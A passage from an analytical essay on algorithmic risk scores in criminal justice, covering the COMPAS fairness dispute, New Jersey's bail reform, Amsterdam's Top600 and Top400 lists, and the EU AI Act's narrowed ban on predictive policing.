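The dispute over race and COMPAS began two months before the Loomis ruling, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). Its journalists compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrest records for the following two years. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. These are false positive rates, the share of people flagged among those who will not offend. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

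Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), writing for the company in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, argued that a judge needs to know what a given score means, and that a score meant about the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures supported this. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants later reoffended.

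Both sides' calculations were correct. A hypothetical tool sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants each into high and low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those marked high risk and 20 per cent of those marked low risk will reoffend. The tool marks 500 people as high risk in group A and 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 500 | 100 |
| Marked high risk and reoffend | 300 | 60 |
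| Marked low risk | 500 | 900 |
| Marked low risk and reoffend | 100 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 600 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 40/760 = 5% |
| Reoffenders marked low risk | 100/400 = 25% | 180/240 = 75% |

The tool passes Northpointe's test of fairness because each label means the same thing in both groups. It badly fails ProPublica's test because, among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are about six times as likely to be marked high risk as those in group B. This result follows from the groups' different reoffending rates, 40 per cent in group A and 24 per cent in group B, and can occur without any cheating or mistakes.

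Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) put the relation into a formula. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, V is the share of those marked high risk who reoffend, and M is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, then the false positive rate is p/(1−p) × (1−V)/V × (1−M). If V and M are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in general. The only exceptions are groups with equal rates of reoffending and tools that predict perfectly.

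A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but "high risk" would then mean different things in the two groups. To raise group B's rate to 33 per cent, the tool would have to move about 267 people in that group from low to high risk. A "high risk" label would then mean a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and only 31 per cent in group B. Some people in group B would go to jail to make the rates match, and nobody in group A would be better off.

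Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, because these studies count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, as they may where patrols are concentrated, policing accounts for part of the difference between 40 and 24 per cent. A label that appears to mean the same thing in both groups would then exaggerate the danger from group A.

This limits how far the Florida figures support recital N. They show that Black defendants there who did not reoffend were more likely to be rated higher risk, but not that judges treated them worse because of it, or that the same judges would have made fewer such mistakes without COMPAS. The example also shows a gap in paragraph 33, where Parliament asks authorities to publish false positive and false negative rates but not to break them down by group. The overall false positive rate in the example is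 240/1,360, or 18 per cent, which hides the difference between 33 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in the other.

### New Jersey and the comparison with judges

In the European Parliament debate of October 2021, Jurzyca objected to a blanket ban on AI wherever it could have legal consequences for an individual. He wanted authorities to use either human or algorithmic decisions, depending on which work better, and gave New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as an example of AI making a system more effective and fairer. He overstated the ban, since paragraph 16 is narrower, but he chose his example well.

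New Jersey's reform took effect on 1 January 2017. Judges almost stopped setting money bail, and the law allowed them to detain dangerous defendants outright after a hearing. Court staff began using the Public Safety Assessment, a points table based on nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and missed court dates. A second table turned the scores into recommended conditions of release. The points are public, so the tool would meet Parliament's demand for openness. But because it makes recommendations to the judge, the ban on "proposing" decisions seems to apply to it more clearly than to COMPAS, which is secret but makes no recommendation. A clerk can also add up the points by hand, so one could doubt that the tool is AI.

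The results were mostly good. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's annual report for 2018, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 three years later, a drop of 44 per cent. The share of released defendants whom prosecutors charged with a new serious offence rose only slightly, from 12.7 per cent in 2014 to 13.7 per cent in 2017. Attendance at court fell from 92.7 to 89.4 per cent, which means that the rate of missed hearings rose by almost half, from 7.3 to 10.6 per cent.

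Racial disparity did not narrow. Black people made up 54 per cent of the jail population in one-day counts in both 2012 and 2018. About 3,000 fewer Black people were in jail on the later date, a large benefit to them and their families. Jurzyca called the new system fairer, but Black people's unchanged share of the jail population does not support that claim.

It is also unclear how much of this was due to the score. The number of people in jail awaiting trial had already fallen to 7,173 by the end of 2016, before the law took effect, which accounts for roughly 1,700 of the total drop of 3,900. The research organisation MDRC (2019) found that the reform reduced the time people spent in jail, but it evaluated all the changes together. A state that gave up money bail without adopting any score might have done about as well.

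Evidence from Kentucky gives some reason to suspect this. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied a law that required judges there to consider a risk score when setting bail. The judges changed their decisions only slightly, and gradually returned to their old habits.

The most direct test of Jurzyca's proposal comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The trial covered one county and one fairly crude tool, but unlike the New Jersey figures, it isolates the effect of the score because it was randomised.

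Other research favours the algorithms. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail cases in New York City and estimated that it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime. That was a simulation in which judges could not override the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real judges who overrode a bail algorithm. They found that 90 per cent of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. A rule of adopting whichever is better, the judge or the algorithm, may therefore give different answers for different tools and for different judges in the same court.

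Jurzyca's rule also requires a measure of "better", and the two groups of 1,000 show that a tool can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Someone has to choose a measure before making the comparison, and that choice is political, as Vitanov said of the whole dispute.

Studies of real bail judges also cast doubt on Vitanov's fear that people will trust algorithms too much. Judges in Kentucky largely followed their own judgment, and most of those Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to override the algorithm less often. His fear may still be justified for police officers, who have less time and training for such decisions.

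Overriding a score is not always a mistake. Miroslav Radačovský, a Slovak member who had been a judge for many years, said in the debate that decisions on guilt and punishment are always individual and that algorithms probably cannot make them. Evidence from Virginia partly supports him. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges there tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the tool advised. The tool counted youth against defendants because it raises the risk of reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. Their decisions may well have been right as sentences, even though they look like errors when treated as predictions.

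## Predicting who will offend: the presumption of innocence and the AI Act

Vitanov's argument about the presumption of innocence applies to a stage before sentencing, when officials put someone on a list because of what that person might do. He objected that such people face serious consequences "before they have carried out the alleged action".

Vitanov took the passage almost verbatim from the summary of Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021). The claim that the very purpose of these systems "is to undermine" the presumption of innocence also appears there, which supports the official record of his speech over the milder version. But elsewhere in the report, Fair Trials accepts that the systems pursue the legitimate aim of preventing crime, so even Vitanov's source gives little support to his accusation of bad intent.

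The report came out in September 2021, too late to shape the resolution, whose text the committee had adopted in June. Paragraph 24, on predictive policing, does not mention the presumption of innocence. Recital Q comes closest to Vitanov's argument. In it, the European Parliament says that in modern criminal law "authorities react to an offence after it has been committed", without assuming that everyone is dangerous and needs constant monitoring.

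That is roughly true of punishment, although states also punish attempts and preparations for terrorism. It is not true of policing, since officers patrol streets and enforce restraining orders to prevent offences. Recital Q is also about surveillance of whole populations, whereas a list of a few hundred names singles people out. The objection to a list has to be about how officials choose the names and what they do to the people on it.

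### Amsterdam's two lists

Amsterdam started the Top600 in 2011 for people who kept committing robberies, burglaries and serious assaults. A case manager coordinates the police, prosecutors and care services around each person, combining quick punishment with help in finding housing, work or treatment. Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme*, found that people already had an average of twelve criminal cases when they entered the list. Vitanov's argument hardly applies to them, because they had already offended repeatedly.

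Fair Trials makes this list look more arbitrary than it was. It reports that one criterion was an appearance before a "bankruptcy judge", and treats this as a clear case of targeting people with money problems. "Bankruptcy judge" is probably a translation error. *Person-centred approach*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives the criterion as an appearance before a prosecutor or "RC" over a serious crime. RC is short for *rechter-commissaris*, which in Dutch law can mean either the examining magistrate in a criminal case or the judge who supervises a bankruptcy.

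The Top400, which the city added in 2015, is a much better example for Vitanov. It covers people from the age of 12 into their early twenties, who can be listed without a conviction. PILP's *Top400* (2022), a study by a Dutch public interest litigation project, reconstructs the selection from more than 4,000 pages of official documents. The city asked each borough for its ten worst "troublemakers". Analysts then based the selection criteria on what those young people had in common, so the resulting profile was bound to resemble the people officials already found troublesome.

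By 2021 a young person could qualify for the list if they had been arrested on suspicion of a serious crime and met three of seven "care" criteria. These included missing a lot of school, changing primary school at least three times, and being involved in a domestic violence incident, even as a victim or witness. The figure of 400 came from the budget, and the city never found enough people to reach it. When the list stood at about 200, councillors asked whether officials could loosen the criteria.

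On 1 July 2016 the city added 125 young people with the help of ProKid+, a police tool that estimated the risk that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. It drew on incidents in which the child had been a suspect, incidents at the child's home address, and the records of people who had been suspects alongside the child. Some of the 125 had no serious offence on record, so case managers struggled to explain the selection to parents. Staff were instructed in an internal briefing not to name the system or mention the predicted likelihood of offending, which left parents unable to contest the prediction.

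Young people stayed on the Top400 for at least two years. Street coaches could watch them and report back, for instance if one had an expensive scooter and no official income. Schools had to report absences, and care services screened younger brothers and sisters. Case managers told the city that police kept asking one boy for his identity papers. As PILP points out, whether someone's time on the list was extended also depended on police records, so extra police attention could keep them on it longer.

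Fair Trials describes the same problem on the Top600. According to a lawyer, police arrested her client Jesse whenever they were looking for a street robber, although no court had convicted him of street robbery. They usually found after a day that he was the wrong man, but the arrests counted towards keeping him on the list. This is the feedback loop from the two-district example, but for one person. The account is his lawyer's, and the police might give a different one.

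Beijersbergen and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre compared people on the Top600 with similar offenders who had narrowly missed the list or never started the programme. Both groups had fewer new criminal cases afterwards, but the drop was smaller among those on the list. The rate of serious crimes fell only in the comparison group. The researchers could find matches for only 43 per cent of the people on the list. They also counted criminal cases rather than crimes, so closer police attention may explain part of the difference.

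Even so, the study provides no evidence that the programme reduced reoffending. Almost everyone in the Top600 group faced at least one new case, so the list was very good at picking people who would offend again, but this accuracy did not make the programme work.

PILP found no independent evaluation of the Top400, but there is one of an earlier version of ProKid, which rated children by colour code. Fair Trials reports that evaluators working for the ministry judged only 1,542 of 2,444 risk ratings correct. Many of the rest came from registration errors or irrelevant incidents. That figure reflects the quality of the records and does not measure how many of the children later offended.

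### Why rare crimes produce false alerts

Prediction was harder for ProKid+ than for the Top600 because few teenagers ever commit a robbery. The European Parliament warns in recital M that routine use of an algorithm with even a small false positive rate can lead to false alerts "outnumbering correct alerts by far".

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 people will commit a certain crime, and that a system flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That 1 per cent is 999 people, so the system flags 1,089 people altogether, and only 90 of them, about 8 per cent, will offend. For half of the people flagged to be future offenders, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent.

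A person flagged by this system is still about 80 times as likely to offend as the average person. That might be a good reason to offer a family voluntary help, but it doesn't justify two years of monitoring well, because eleven out of twelve flagged people would never have committed the crime.

The problem is smaller when the crime is common in the group. If 10,000 of the 100,000 were going to offend, the same system would flag 9,000 people correctly and 900 wrongly, so 91 per cent of its alerts would be right. Recital M is therefore a strong argument against searching a whole city for future robbers, but a weak one against a list of prolific offenders.

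### Does the presumption apply before a charge?

Article 48 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights protect people who have been "charged". A 2016 EU directive also covers suspects, but only those suspected of an offence that has allegedly happened. A child whom ProKid+ flags for a future robbery has not been charged and is not a suspect in this sense.

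Fair Trials concedes most of this. It says it is "unclear" whether these systems breach the legal presumption, as opposed to the moral one. It acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights generally does not apply the presumption to measures taken before a charge, and does not treat preventive surveillance as a criminal penalty. Its best counterargument is that the court looks beyond formalities and may treat someone as "charged" once the authorities' suspicion has substantially affected their situation. But this still requires an alleged offence, and a forecast does not involve one.

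Legal philosophers disagree about whether the right ought to stop there. Larry Laudan (2005), in *The Presumption of Innocence*, treats it as a rule that the people who decide a trial must start without assuming guilt and look only at the proof. On that reading the police cannot violate it, and they could hardly investigate anyone if they had to presume everybody innocent. Antony Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, argues more broadly that a state owes its citizens a kind of trust, including trust that they will not commit crimes in the future.

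Duff's view explains what is wrong with the Top400. A child who witnessed violence at home has done nothing to lose the trust Duff describes. But a forecast is not in itself an accusation. An insurer that charges young drivers more is not accusing any of them of causing a crash. A list comes closer to a verdict when its consequences resemble punishment, as constant identity checks do.

Katerina Hadjimatheou (2017), in *Surveillance Technologies, Wrongful Criminalisation, and the Presumption of Innocence*, adds that surveillance can also protect innocent people, for example by clearing someone of a crime. Crime prediction offers no such benefit to the person it flags, because no evidence can clear them of a crime that hasn't happened.

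Judges have addressed similar concerns through the right to private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that storing unconvicted people's DNA indefinitely breached Article 8, partly because of the stigma of treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence in the same way as convicts. In 2020 a court in The Hague also relied on Article 8 when it stopped a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, and it did not rule on the complaint about a fair trial.

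Campaigners planning to sue Amsterdam over the Top400 made the same choice. Their legal analysis relied on data protection law, children's rights and Article 8, according to *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) by Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital rights group that would have brought the case. Vitanov's complaint that officials burden people for things they have not done is serious, but he probably invoked the wrong right. As the law stands, the complaint has a better chance if it is based on privacy.

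### From opposition to a narrow ban

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act allowed predicting who will offend as a high-risk use, subject to requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. In 2022, the two members steering the bill through Parliament, Benifei and Tudorache, backed a ban. Tudorache had wanted to improve the technology instead in 2021, but by June 2023 he was telling members, "We don't want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop" (European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023)).

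There is little sign that Vitanov brought this about. *Leading European Parliament figures agree to ban predictive policing and justice AI*, published by Fair Trials, presents the two members' decision as following Fair Trials' own call for a ban, and does not mention him. In Fair Trials' *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law*, Birgit Sippel, a German member of Vitanov's group, does argue for the ban in language very close to paragraph 24 of the resolution, but that language goes back to in 't Veld's amendment.

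Vitanov spoke for the S&D in the debate of 13 June 2023 and did not mention crime prediction. He welcomed the bill as a balance between rights and innovation, then attacked EPP amendments that would have loosened its limits on biometric identification. He told a story about soldiers who had evaded a Pentagon detection system by doing somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes. He concluded that people who want to hide from AI will manage it, and "always the innocent will suffer". Much of the rest repeated his 2021 speech almost word for word. He probably voted for the bill the next day, since he had spoken for it, but the debate record includes no roll call for that vote or the final one in March 2024.

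The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 was close to paragraph 24. It would have banned risk assessments of individuals or groups, for criminal and even administrative offences, if the assessments relied on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban became much narrower when national governments negotiated the final version with Parliament.

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police who have a witness and a fingerprint may therefore use software to help them assess a suspect, but they may not pick the suspect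 by having software rank the residents of a district by age, debts and address.

The word "solely" has the same weakness as the "sole basis" rule in paragraph 24, since a police force can try to avoid the ban by adding one more factor. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, any added factor must be real, substantial and meaningful, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. They also generally leave place-based forecasting outside the ban, unless a system turns the risk of an area into a score for a particular person.

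The legislators thus ended up closer to Lenaers's warning than to in 't Veld's opposition, the two positions in paragraph 24. They may not have taken the idea from him, since EU data protection law already restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

Amsterdam's lists probably fall outside the AI Act, and therefore its ban, because the Act does not generally treat software that only applies rules written by people as AI. The Algorithm Register describes a procedure in which staff count arrests, school reports and other entries and check who meets every criterion. The ban is more likely to cover ProKid+, which is a statistical model. The city could reply that analysts and case managers can reverse any selection. Whether that is enough would depend on how often they do so and on what they know about the child beyond the data behind the score.

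On most other points, too, the Act gives less than the 2021 resolution asked for.

| What Parliament asked for in 2021 | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| No police predictions about individuals or groups (paragraph 24) | A ban for individuals only, and only for predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| A ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions (paragraph 16) | Courts may use AI to help apply the law to a case, as a high-risk system |
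| A compulsory assessment of effects on rights, public as far as possible (paragraph 20) | Compulsory for high-risk police and court tools, but police register theirs in a non-public part of the EU database |
| Regular independent audits with public results (paragraph 21) | Vendors mostly check their own police and court tools, and authorities can investigate |
| Publication of error rates (paragraph 33) | Vendors must tell the user how accurate a high-risk tool is, but need not tell the public |

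High-risk tools include those that use more than profiling alone to assess the risk of offending or reoffending. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for these tools were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for police and court tools. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the tools they were already using comply.

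### What police still use

European authorities still predict who will offend. In early 2025 Spain's interior ministry introduced a new version of VioGén, which estimates the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him for violence. Vitanov's argument is weaker here, because the prediction starts from a reported offence and an identifiable person may need protection. In Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 police forces had used predictive systems, including 11 that had used them to assess individuals.

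In September 2025 the Algorithm Register still listed both Amsterdam programmes as in use, with the Top400 under its new name, Safe Alternative. The city had already decided to replace them in 2026, mainly because of the evaluation of the Top600. It also dropped the aim of keeping younger siblings out of crime because this had stigmatised them, as NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reported.

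According to *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from the participating neighbouring municipality of Amstelveen, police, boroughs, prisons and care providers nominate people under the new method. Staff then weigh fixed criteria together with each person's circumstances, and regularly review whether the measures are still proportionate. The reviews are an improvement, but nominations give officials more discretion than the old Top600 criteria did, and the Top400 began with officials naming troublemakers. Because the new method is less automated, the AI Act is also less likely to apply.

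Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The ban came too late for the young people ProKid+ had selected, because the city had stopped using the algorithm after two years. In talks with Bits of Freedom, officials agreed to end covert observation by street coaches and to limit data sharing with schools. A settlement seemed close until the mayor, Femke Halsema, refused to approve it, saying the city had done nothing unlawful. The agreed changes had weakened the legal case, and the campaigners decided not to sue. They had also asked the city to compensate those the algorithm selected and to admit that the practice was unethical, but it did neither.
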